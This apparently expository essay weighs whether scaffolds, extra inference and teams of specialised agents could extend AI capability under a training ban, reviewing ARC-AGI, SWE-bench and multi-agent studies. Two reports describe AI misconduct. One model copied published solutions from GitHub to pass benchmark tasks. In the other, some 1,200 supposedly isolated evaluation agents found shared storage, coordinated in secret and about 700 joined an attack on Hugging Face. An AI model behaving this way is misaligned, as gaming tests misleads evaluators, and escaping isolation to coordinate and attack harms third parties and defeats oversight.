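### Land's ARC-AGI-2 system

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles published by the ARC Prize foundation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a scaffold that generates up to 29 candidate solutions with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some candidates come from a text version of the puzzle, some from an image, and some from a program the model writes. Three separate runs of GPT-5.2 then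 read all the candidates and their reasoning together and vote on the two best.

The system scored 72.9% on puzzles that Land had not seen, at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 on its own, at its highest standard setting, scored 52.9% for $1.90 per puzzle, and Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% for $2.40. The scaffold therefore scored 20 percentage points higher than the best of its models alone, at about twenty times the cost.

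Land did not test the system against a single model with an equal budget, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the extra computation. The leaderboard allows a rough comparison. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 per puzzle, eight times as much as GPT-5.2, and scored 54.2%, about one point higher. Land's system cost $19.69 per puzzle and scored 76.1% on the public puzzles, so the variety of the candidates and the way of choosing among them seem to have mattered more than the spending. But the two sets of puzzles differ, Land had tuned the system on the public ones, and prices are a poor measure of computation. In the public run, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 also failed.

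That run also shows how much a better verifier would have helped. At least one candidate was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids (86%), but the system solved only 128 (77%). In 17 cases the judges saw a correct answer but chose something else. Taking the two most common answers would have solved about 120, so the judges did help. In one puzzle, they picked the only correct candidate even though 12 others agreed on one wrong grid and 8 on another.

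Land had first tried scoring each candidate by whether its reasoning looked logical. This failed because a rule can fit every example and still be wrong for the new grid. No candidate was right for 23 of the grids, so even a perfect verifier could not have selected a correct answer for them. But the judges solved one of these by combining parts of several wrong answers.

### Errors in long tasks

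Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. Suppose the scaffold catches every error and has the model retry that step once. Both attempts at a step fail only one time in 10,000, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.9999^100, or about 99%. The retries add an average of one step to the task, not counting the checking.

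The calculation assumes the check never misses an error. If it catches only half of them, the chance of finishing falls to about 60%. Retrying also helps less if the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

Programming is unusually well suited to this method because compilers and test suites report many errors automatically, but the tests are often less reliable than they look. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public tasks of a popular benchmark in which an agent modifies real software and hidden tests grade the result, and repaired or removed 480 of them. In 141 tasks, the tests demanded something that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. In 34, the tests were too weak. One would have passed a data cache whose read function always failed and whose write function did nothing. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours, even though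 the software already had tests written by professionals.

### Memory and tools

A language model retains nothing between calls except the text the scaffold gives it. It can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A long task soon produces more text than the window can hold, so someone has to decide what to keep.

ARC-AGI-3, another ARC Prize benchmark, puts heavy demands on memory. It consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how many actions it takes compared with people.

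In July 2026 OpenAI looked into why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly at these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which means summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

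OpenAI had an interest in a better score, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses on non-public games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the Provider Adapter harness retains the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
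|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

Extra computation can't explain the difference. The Provider Adapter runs were cheaper at every setting, and they used 49% fewer tokens on the games Astra solved under both harnesses. Astra also did far better with the Provider Adapter and reasoning turned off than with the other harness at maximum reasoning effort.

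It is less clear how much the scaffold added, because the gain depends on the baseline. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and ChatGPT already runs them that way. The Standard harness withheld that reasoning, so much of the 37-point difference probably comes from restoring it. A product that already retains the reasoning could not gain those points again.

An agent that already works well is a fairer starting point. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with ordinary coding agents, which could write programs and keep their own notes. It added a file that recorded every action and the resulting board, and told the agents to search it with code. With the same limit of 500 actions per game, this raised scores on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by 15.7 to 21.0 points, depending on the model.

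For GPT-5.5 the average rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Fox and colleagues then gave the agent the log but took its tools away and restored them one at a time:

| Tools available, with the complete log | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Reading files | 23.1% |
| Adding text search | 27.2% |
| Adding Python | 38.3% |
| Adding writing and editing of files | 41.2% |

An agent that could only read the log gained little from it. Most of the gain came from running programs on the log. In one game, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, the agent that could run programs wrote its own simulation of the rules and searched it for routes of over 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without the log averaged 34.2%. The log made little difference in games where the current board showed nearly everything the player needed.

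The model still mattered a great deal. Even with a good memory and repeated attempts, GPT-5.5 did not match Anthropic's Fable 5. With this harness and the same limit on actions, GPT-5.5 scored 60.1% when counting the best of five runs per game, while Fable 5 scored 82.1% with the better of two.

The most dramatic claim is for Strands Agents, an open-source harness built on the PRO-LONG design. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the harness and 30.16% without it. The result is the vendor's own and covers 25 games, the number in the public set. Developers can study the public games beforehand, so the two scores are probably not comparable. Still, if the result is even roughly right, a good scaffold brought an older model level with Astra on this one benchmark.

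### Comparisons between coding harnesses

Most other comparisons come from programming, where the differences are smaller. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two Chinese models in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 tasks. Each model's success rate varied by at most 8 percentage points across harnesses, which is barely distinguishable from chance with so few tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% of the tasks in the Goose harness and 50% in OpenCode, but OpenCode used 40 times as many tokens per solved task. Some of that gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens. Most of the extra computation apparently went to rereading a growing record of the conversation.

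Public leaderboards show larger effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examines entries for SWE-bench, another benchmark based on real software problems. When a model appears in several scaffolds, its best and worst scores typically differ by 15.6 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points from a change of harness, while six leading models in a single harness scored within 4.9 points of each other. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds a much smaller effect for recent Claude and Gemini models, which score only 2 to 4 points higher in their developers' own scaffolds than in an open-source one.

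| Source | Different scaffolds, same model | Different models, same scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | 0–8 points | 4–10 points |
| *Coding Agents Have Converged* | 15.6 points (median range) | 12.0 points (median range) |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 2–4 points | 24 points |

The columns differ partly because the studies compare different things. The 24-point gap is between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Opus 4, while the 4.9-point gap is between leading models on one leaderboard. Changing the scaffold can therefore matter more than switching to a rival's current model, but less than waiting for a new generation.

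The leaderboard figures also overstate the effect of the scaffold. Teams that build better scaffolds may also work harder on everything else. Resubmissions of the same scaffold with the same model differ by a median of 5.4 points, and one team's resubmissions went from solving 198 of 500 problems to solving 314 as the team kept changing the scaffold. In a test with only 15 customer-service tasks, *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that switching scaffolds moved GPT-4o's score by up to 27 points, but random variation accounted for about 13 points.

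Tools can inflate an agent's score in a simpler way, by letting it copy published answers. While repairing their benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Looking up an answer is a real ability, but it doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved yet.

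### Gains measured in training computation

To assess a ban on training, it would be more useful to know how much extra training would match each improvement. Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a measure of this, the compute-equivalent gain, in 2023. They studied models from the GPT-4 era and earlier, so their work is now mostly of historical interest.

No such figure exists for Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9%. To get one, somebody would have to train larger versions of Astra and run them in the Standard harness until one reached 99.9%. The better harness might also have helped more than the scores show, because 99.9% is almost the maximum.

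*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) roughly estimates reasoning models' gain at 10 on certain mathematics and science benchmarks. Only part of this gain comes from running a fixed model for longer, because developers have to train a model to reason before it can use the extra inference well. Frontier models already include the gain, so nobody can add it to them again.

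Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis during a fellowship with MIRI's governance team, and it does not necessarily represent MIRI's view. He collected public test results for many models and sorted them by training computation and the number of tokens the models wrote. The best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, while the best trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

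Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference for one order of magnitude less training, or a factor of about 25, but his token counts give a factor of about 14. The increase is smaller still when measured in computation, because a model with less training is usually also smaller. Under the Chinchilla rule of thumb, a model trained with a tenth of the computation is about a third the size and needs about a third as much computation per token. Fourteen times the tokens would then take between four and five times the computation.

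A ratio like this can't be extended indefinitely. In every half-year of data that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores flattened as models used more tokens, and past some point using more didn't help. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* also reports that scores typically level off with longer thinking time. Newer models can generally use more tokens before this happens. Models with more training also tend to do better at any given number of tokens, so the highest scores needed both more training and more tokens.

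How much the extra tokens help also depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models released together by OpenAI, one trained with about nine times as much computation as the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens. On a customer-service test, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it. Overall, the larger model had its biggest advantage on the harder benchmarks, which makes it harder to compensate for a small model by running it longer.

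The data are limited, and the training figures for most closed models are estimates. Part of the flattening may come from the tests, since no score can go above 100%. More seriously, the analysis covers single runs and leaves out repeated attempts with a verifier, the method for which the 92% calculation shows a large gain.

### Ord's argument and the reply from a MIRI fellow

The philosopher Toby Ord warned in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that inference scaling could "derail" rules that rely on training computation. The October version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), says more cautiously that it could "potentially undermine" them. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. If that is possible, a developer could obey the MIRI ceiling and still match a model trained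 with a thousand times the permitted computation.

Ord expects the threat to appear first in a few important tasks. Few people could afford to run a model at 10,000 times the usual cost on every task, but many could afford it for a single task. Suppose a model of 91 billion parameters, about the size that a 10^24 FLOP run produces, normally uses a million tokens on a task. Using 10,000 times as many tokens would take about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Sixteen H100s, which the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, could do this in a day or two.

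Regulators would also find such a system harder to anticipate. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that pretraining let them roughly forecast a model's abilities from the chips and data that went into it. They could also focus on the few companies able to afford the largest runs. If more of the ability comes from inference, they lose much of both advantages.

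Ruiloba Portilla replies that a developer can't simply scale inference until a small model matches a huge one. He and Ord roughly agree on the rate at which inference can replace training, but disagree about how far that rate holds. Ord's example exchanges a factor of 10,000 in inference for a factor of 1,000 in training. Ruiloba Portilla measured the exchange over a factor of ten in training. Compounded three times to reach 1,000, his measurements give a factor of between 3,000 and 16,000 in inference, depending on whether one uses his token counts or his summary of them. He thinks the plateaus make it unlikely that the rate holds that far.

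Ord accepts that current methods plateau and that getting past the plateaus takes substantial research, but he thinks companies are doing that research successfully. For example, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. This supports his argument only in part, because being able to use that much computation doesn't mean that the extra computation replaced a thousandfold increase in training.

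The outcome probably depends on the kind of task. Where a reliable verifier exists, repeated attempts can keep finding solutions long after a single chain of reasoning has stopped improving, and Ord himself expects the largest benefits for work that can be checked objectively. Most other work has no way to choose among thousands of answers, so gains are likely to plateau early. Ruiloba Portilla's data don't include repeated attempts, so they can't settle the question for checkable work.

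Neither wants to abandon limits on training. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the thresholds remain useful if regulators allow for the jump that inference can provide. Ord thinks the most capable systems will still be those with a lot of training, because large models benefit from extra inference too. This is reassuring in ordinary regulation, where the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. It is less reassuring under a ban, because models trained with far more than 10^24 FLOP are already in use and their owners can give them more inference as well. The most important question is then how much more capable extra inference could make Astra, and no one has measured that over anything like a 10,000-fold increase.

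The cost of inference limits how widely these gains can spread. Ord notes that a system that needs 100 times as much inference can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. A ban might therefore leave a few organisations with very capable systems for special purposes, while most people use something much weaker. But inference has been getting cheaper quickly. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks has typically fallen 73-fold a year, although his estimates vary widely. Much of that fall came from better models, whose development a ban would slow.

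### The capability stack

A broader version of this argument concerns a moratorium on new data centres. It divides an AI system's capability into six layers: pretraining, post-training, the amount of inference, the scaffold, the context (the prompts, instructions and documents that the model reads), and the surrounding software and data, which people increasingly adapt for use by AI. A moratorium would restrict the first three layers by limiting computation, but would hardly affect the last three, which consist of text files, short programs and ideas. A ban on training alone would restrict even less, because it would also leave inference unrestricted.

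People who favour this picture also have doubts about it. The biggest gains may come first, in which case all the upper layers together might make a fixed model two or three times as capable, in some loose sense, rather than ten times. Developers also need inference to test their scaffolds, so a chip shortage would slow them. Some ambitious designs, such as large teams of agents, may not work well without better models, and a ban would prevent those models from being trained.

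Scaffolds do seem to matter less on a given benchmark as models improve. Land expected the gap between his system and the best single model to narrow, and reported that newer models were already closing it at a fraction of the cost. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the open model Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent, a harness of about 200 lines of code. Astra solved 96.9% in OpenAI's much more elaborate Codex, which is not a statistically significant difference. When a model already solves nearly every task in a simple harness, a better scaffold can barely raise its score.

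But scaffolds can still help strong models on longer tasks. The complete log in Fox and colleagues' experiments helped Fable 5 about as much as it helped weaker models. They also tested it on NetHack, a dungeon game that can take over 10,000 actions and ends for good when the player dies. The agent played five games in a row with its log intact. With GPT-5.6, its best scores averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. With Kimi K3, they averaged 11.3%, compared with 5.1%. GPT-5.6, the stronger model, gained more points, but both models roughly doubled their scores.

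The tendency for gains to shrink is also weaker evidence about a ban than it seems. Scaffolds lose value partly because the next model can do without them. Under a ban, a scaffold that adds ten points to the last legal frontier model would keep adding ten points, and developers would have years to find others that add more. Progress would stop only when they ran out of ideas that work with that model.

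The shortage of verifiers is a more serious obstacle. A scaffold can use a test suite, a proof checker or a game's score to check whether it has succeeded, but nothing comparable exists for judging a business plan, a legal strategy or a manager's decision. The model can judge its own work to some extent, as Land's system did, but that system still passed over a correct answer in 17 of 144 cases, on puzzles far more clear-cut than most office work. AGI in the sense used here has to cover all the tasks people routinely perform, so large gains in mathematics and programming aren't enough.

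Gains don't reliably transfer between tasks either. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how well the ranking of models in one scaffold predicts their ranking in another, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. The result was 0.85 for a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, but only 0.15 for one on using websites, with a very wide margin of error. The paper also finds that a scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising the total. Similarly, in Vats and Golev's small sample, a harness called OpenHands solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing new software, while Goose and OpenCode each solved 38%, but OpenHands did worse than both on machine learning tasks.

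Simple scaffolds may transfer to new settings better than elaborate ones. The survey of agent systems found that a scaffold's complexity did not predict how well it worked. PRO-LONG's instructions to the model are about 30 lines long, and its log improved results in two quite different settings with models from three companies. Both settings were games, though, in which the computer records everything that happens and reports the result of each move. ARC Prize says that its games, with their fixed rules and definite goals, don't represent the complexity of the real world, and it doesn't consider Astra's near-perfect score proof of AGI.

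## Assembling general ability from narrow systems

A scaffold can connect a model to other AI systems as well as to ordinary tools. A hospital might have one program that reads X-rays and another that predicts how proteins fold. Each is a narrow system, built to perform well in a limited domain. A developer could add an orchestrator, a component that divides a task, assigns each part to the right program and combines the results. If people kept adding narrow systems, each trained legally under a ban, the collection might eventually do everything that people routinely do, although no single system in it could.

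### Comprehensive AI Services and patchwork AGI

The best-known version of this idea is Comprehensive AI Services, which the engineer K. Eric Drexler described in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises his view as the claim that superintelligent capabilities are more likely to come from coordinating many task-specific services than from a single agent. In Drexler's account, one of these services is developing new ones, so the collection could grow whenever somebody needed something it couldn't yet do.

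Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a similar argument about AGI. Their "patchwork AGI hypothesis" is that general ability may first appear in a group of cooperating agents, none of which has it alone. They compare such a group to a research institute, which can solve problems too hard for any one of its scientists. They don't claim that today's agents already form such a group.

The paper's example is a financial report. Agent A, the orchestrator, receives the request and divides it up. Agent B searches for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to look for trends in the figures. Agent A then turns the results into a summary. The group can produce the report, although no member could do so alone. However, Agent A makes most of the judgements, since it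 has to decide what belongs in a financial report, which agent can supply each part, and whether the parts fit together.

Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to favor combining narrow systems. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Developers also tune scaffolds to a particular field, often making them worse at other work, which turns similar models into specialists. Standard protocols, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier for agents to find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents becomes almost free, the network could grow quickly, and a better orchestrator could then produce general ability quite suddenly. General ability might also appear without a central orchestrator if agents could buy the skills they lacked from one another.

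There is also a philosophical objection that such a collection wouldn't be intelligent. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell argued in 2025 that intelligence means solving many problems with a few general ideas, and that "vast assemblages of diverse calculators" don't qualify. Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that human experts don't qualify either. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases, and chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. In one experiment, people read a story about a general who splits his army to capture a fortress, then tried to solve a medical problem with the same structure. Only three of 15 found the solution without being told that the story was relevant. Kilov argues that if this brittle expertise counts as intelligence, an "archipelago" of millions of specialised modules should too.

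Kilov may well be right about the word. But a neurologist who is bad at cardiology can study it, and can also book a flight, calm an upset patient or learn a new computer system. Kilov's evidence shows that expertise transfers poorly between fields, but not that people manage without some general ability to learn and to handle problems outside their field. He also doesn't explain what would choose the right module for a new problem.

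### Narrow systems and specialised agents

In arguments for a patchwork, the word "specialist" often covers two very different kinds of system. One is a narrow model such as a protein-structure predictor, which takes a sequence of amino acids and returns a shape, and can't do an unrelated task such as writing a letter. The other is a general language model with particular tools and instructions, which is almost certainly how developers would build Agents B, C and D. Agent B could probably do much of Agent D's work if it had a tool for running code.

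*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes the specialisation in today's AI groups as often superficial. It usually comes from prompting a general model or from letting general agents divide the work among themselves, and the gains often come from working in parallel. The paper is about the later step from AGI to superintelligence, but the observation applies here too. A successful team of this kind shows that organisation can get more out of general models, but it is weak evidence that narrow systems would add up to a general one.

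A ban like the MIRI draft would leave both kinds of specialist available, but truly narrow systems may be hard to build for much ordinary work. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) examines how skills in a neural network can build on one another in a hierarchy. A chess program needs only the rules and a great many games, whereas a program that reviews contracts needs a command of ordinary language, information about what the parties' businesses do, and the ability to detect clauses that would have absurd results. If a narrow skill depends on that much else, the developer has to train a fairly general model to get it. Office work is more like reviewing contracts than playing chess, so a collection of only narrow systems would probably have its largest gaps in office work.

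### Tasks without a specialist

A fixed collection of specialists covers only the tasks that somebody foresaw. *Position* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the most formal case for specialists, and its assumptions contain this limit. It assumes that the world contains K kinds of task. A router, a very simple orchestrator, identifies the kind of task and passes the input to the matching specialist.

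Their main argument is about how much data a learner needs. Suppose an input has D independent features, but any one kind of task depends on only d of them. Leaving out constants, they estimate the errors after training on N examples as

single model: N^(−1/D)

specialists: K × (N/K)^(−1/d)

With D = 10, d = 2, K = 5 and a million examples, the single model's error is about 0.25 and the specialists' combined error is about 0.011. The specialists do better because each learns a much simpler task.

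The comparison is unfair to the single model, though. The first formula describes a learner that knows nothing about the structure of the problem and has to cover every combination of the ten features. A real neural network can discover that some features don't matter for a task, and what it learns on one task can help with another. The formula for specialists is also based on a router that makes almost no mistakes.

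Liao and colleagues also estimate the router's error, which for a neural network grows roughly with √(K/M), where K is the number of specialists and M is the number of examples used to train the router. They conclude that there is a best number of specialists, because too few give too little specialisation and too many cause routing mistakes. But they say the term K × C / N^(1/d) falls as specialists are added, when as written it rises with K unless the constant C falls faster, which leaves a gap in the proof. More importantly, K is fixed from the start, so the argument doesn't cover a task outside the list.

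A router that assigns a fixed list of tasks to narrow AI systems can itself be narrow, like a program that sorts post. A request to move a company's office to another country requires a more general orchestrator. It has to work out that the move involves a lease, visas, tax and employees' concerns, find a specialist for each, notice that none of them handles the pension scheme, and recognise bad advice. The orchestrator doesn't need to be an expert in tax law, but it does need to understand requests in almost any field, which is a large part of general ability.

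In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, Chang (2026) thinks AI lacks a layer of control above the language model. This layer would direct the model to relevant knowledge, check that its reasoning supports its answer, keep a record of earlier commitments, and decide when to answer or refuse. But he still considers the pretrained language model underneath "necessary".

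Under a ban on new frontier training, that requirement is easy to meet, because anyone may use an existing general model as the orchestrator. The specialists matter mainly where they are better than that model. Developers could find its weak points one at a time and train a narrow system for each, within the limit. This could greatly extend the range of tasks that the last legal frontier model can handle. It would not help much with tasks that the model cannot divide up or check, and the ban would prevent anyone from training a much better orchestrator in the usual way.

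The orchestrator may not need to be the strongest model in the group. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested mixed teams on a benchmark that requires finding information across many web pages. For models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alike, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers. Among the Claude models, the team with the weak orchestrator also beat a team using only the strong model, by 42% to 32%. But this was unusual, and centrally organised teams that mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the strong model. The weak orchestrators were also general language models, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the experiment didn't test whether a narrow orchestrator would work.

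People could supply the missing generality instead. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if people do the planning, the claim becomes almost trivial, since a company that uses specialised software would qualify as patchwork AGI. They would still apply the term, in a weaker sense, to a group in which AI agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical tasks.

A market might also replace the orchestrator. Prices can direct work to whoever does it most cheaply, without anyone having to understand the whole project. But someone still has to describe each job, judge whether a seller can do it, and check the result. People do this in existing markets. Without them, the agents would have to do it, and for unfamiliar work they would need much the same general ability as an orchestrator.

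### Experiments with teams of agents

Kim and colleagues, at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran the most systematic comparison of single agents and teams. They tested nine models in five arrangements on six benchmarks. This gave 260 combinations rather than 270, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. In one arrangement, a single agent did everything. In another, several agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In the other three, the agents worked under a central orchestrator, discussed the task as equals, or did both. Every arrangement had the same tools and overall budget.

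| Benchmark | Work | One agent | Team with orchestrator | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Junior analyst's tasks | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | about 21% |
| WorkBench | Common business activities | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
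| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

The scores are average success rates across the models. On the financial tasks, the orchestrator raised success by 80.8% relative to a single agent. The agents could work in parallel, with one studying regulation and news, another reading company filings, and a third assessing the effect on operations. These tasks are close to the financial report example chosen by proponents of the patchwork hypothesis, so the result gives the hypothesis some support.

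On PlanCraft, the teams did much worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished. A team with an orchestrator had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did anything useful. Agents working separately did worst, with a success rate 70% below the single agent's.

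Across all the benchmarks and team designs, the average change from using a team was −0.3%. Communication also grows faster than the team. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns the agents take, T, to the number of agents, n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 157 turns for ten agents, while a single agent averaged 7. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell.

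Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, and agents with an orchestrator 4.4-fold. These figures need some care because they are estimates of the extra effort caused by coordination failures, based on records of the agents' work. The effect on finished tasks was much smaller. Separate agents failed 63% of the time and a single agent 53%, a ratio of about 1.2, while teams with an orchestrator failed hardly more often than the single agent.

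They also conclude that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. On WorkBench, though, a single agent scored well above that level, and agents that discussed the work still did better, at 66.4%. The statistical evidence for the threshold is also much weaker in an analysis that accounts for the small number of benchmarks. The threshold is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't establish a limit on what teams of agents can do.

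The token budget matters more for a ban. The average attempt used 4,800 tokens, which is very little for agents that may now work for hours. Four agents sharing that budget have 1,200 tokens each, and messages between them use some of those tokens. A ban that doesn't cap inference would let a developer give every agent a full budget. The experiment shows that a team is often a poor way to use a small amount of computation, but it is much weaker evidence about what a team could do with a large amount.

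Stronger models won't necessarily work better together. Another *Position* paper (2026), on how the connections between agents affect safety and fairness, reports that groups of large models reach near-total agreement and correct almost none of their errors. Smaller models stay more independent. More capable models write more persuasive explanations, which makes the others more likely to defer to a mistake. This is only a tendency, since the judges in Land's puzzle system once correctly overruled a large majority.

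None of these teams contained a truly narrow system. The agents in Kim and colleagues' main experiment were copies of a general model with different role instructions. Experiments that combined protein predictors, robot controllers and other narrow systems to do a wide range of work would test the patchwork hypothesis much better.

### Complementary skills and the limits of coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, approach the problem as economists would, with a mathematical model of firms. They don't report an experiment. In their simplest example, each worker has a score for coding and one for writing. A coder has 9 and 1, a writer has 1 and 9. The competence of a group is the harmonic mean of its average scores a and b:

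L = 2 / (1/a + 1/b)

A weak area lowers this kind of average sharply. A group of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8. A group with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5. Imas and colleagues call this gain "mosaic intelligence". It is the clearest form of the patchwork idea, because the group improves greatly without any member improving.

By the same formula, a missing specialist can greatly reduce a group's competence. A group with a coding score of 9 but a writing score of only 0.1 would have a competence of about 0.2, and raising the coding score to 90 would barely change that. A group that is superhuman in many fields could still fail at a job that requires one skill it lacks.

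Coordination enters through the size of the group. For m workers with an average coordination score c, the model gives

output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the net cost of working with more colleagues, as long as c is below 1. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

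At the specialists' coordination score of c = 0.75, the best group size is six. Better skills raise everybody's output but don't change the best size. Better coordination increases it, to 34 at c = 0.95. Once c exceeds 1, larger groups always produce more per worker, so nothing inside the group limits its growth.

Imas and colleagues chose this formula for illustration and admit that it is a little ad hoc, so the group sizes aren't predictions. The model is useful because it separates competence from coordination, which a ban would affect differently. Training better general models is one way to raise competence. Coordination may also improve through better protocols, memory and ways of dividing work, which need no large training run. AI agents have some natural advantages in coordination, since copies of one model can hand over their complete working state without explaining it.

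So far, AI agents seem to coordinate rather badly. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, whom Imas and colleagues cite, attributes less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination between agents, as opposed to single agents working for longer. Agents trained together tend to end up working separately.

Imas and colleagues give another example. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation found a shared storage area and improvised a message board on it. They exchanged some 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the evaluation would grade them, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents weren't doing their assigned tasks. But it can just as easily support the opposite conclusion, because hundreds of agents organised themselves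 around a common goal without a designed orchestrator, which is roughly what Tomašev and colleagues warn might happen. These were again general agents, so the incident is evidence about coordination but provides little evidence about narrow skills.

In the model, mosaic intelligence mostly favours people, because AI workers are all copies of one system and share its weaknesses, while people differ. A firm of people with complementary strengths can therefore beat an AI that is better than the average person. Developers could give AI the same advantage by combining different systems, but how much existing systems differ is an open question, since many were trained on much the same text.

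### Experts joined inside one model

Developers can also combine specialists inside one set of weights. Many current models use a design called mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks. Liao and colleagues note that this works on the same principle as their router. However, developers usually train the sub-networks together in one run, and the sub-networks need not correspond to subjects that a person would recognise.

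Model merging combines separately trained models into one, most simply by averaging their weights. Averaging unrelated models generally produces nonsense, because each stores its abilities in different places. It works much better with fine-tuned copies of the same original, since the copies remain fairly similar.

Branch-Train-MiX, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, keeps more of what each copy has learned. The developer copies a general model several times and trains each copy on a different subject, such as mathematics or programming. The copies train independently, so they can be in different places. The developer then combines their feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's knowledge, as separate experts in a single model and averages most of the other weights. A shorter round of training teaches a router which experts to use for each token.

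FlexOlmo, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2025, removes the need for that joint round. Each participant trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, which keeps the experts compatible. Participants can later combine the experts without sharing their data, and remove any of them afterward. The developers reported that the combined model outperformed an ordinary mixture of experts trained with the same amount of computation, though it was far smaller than frontier models.

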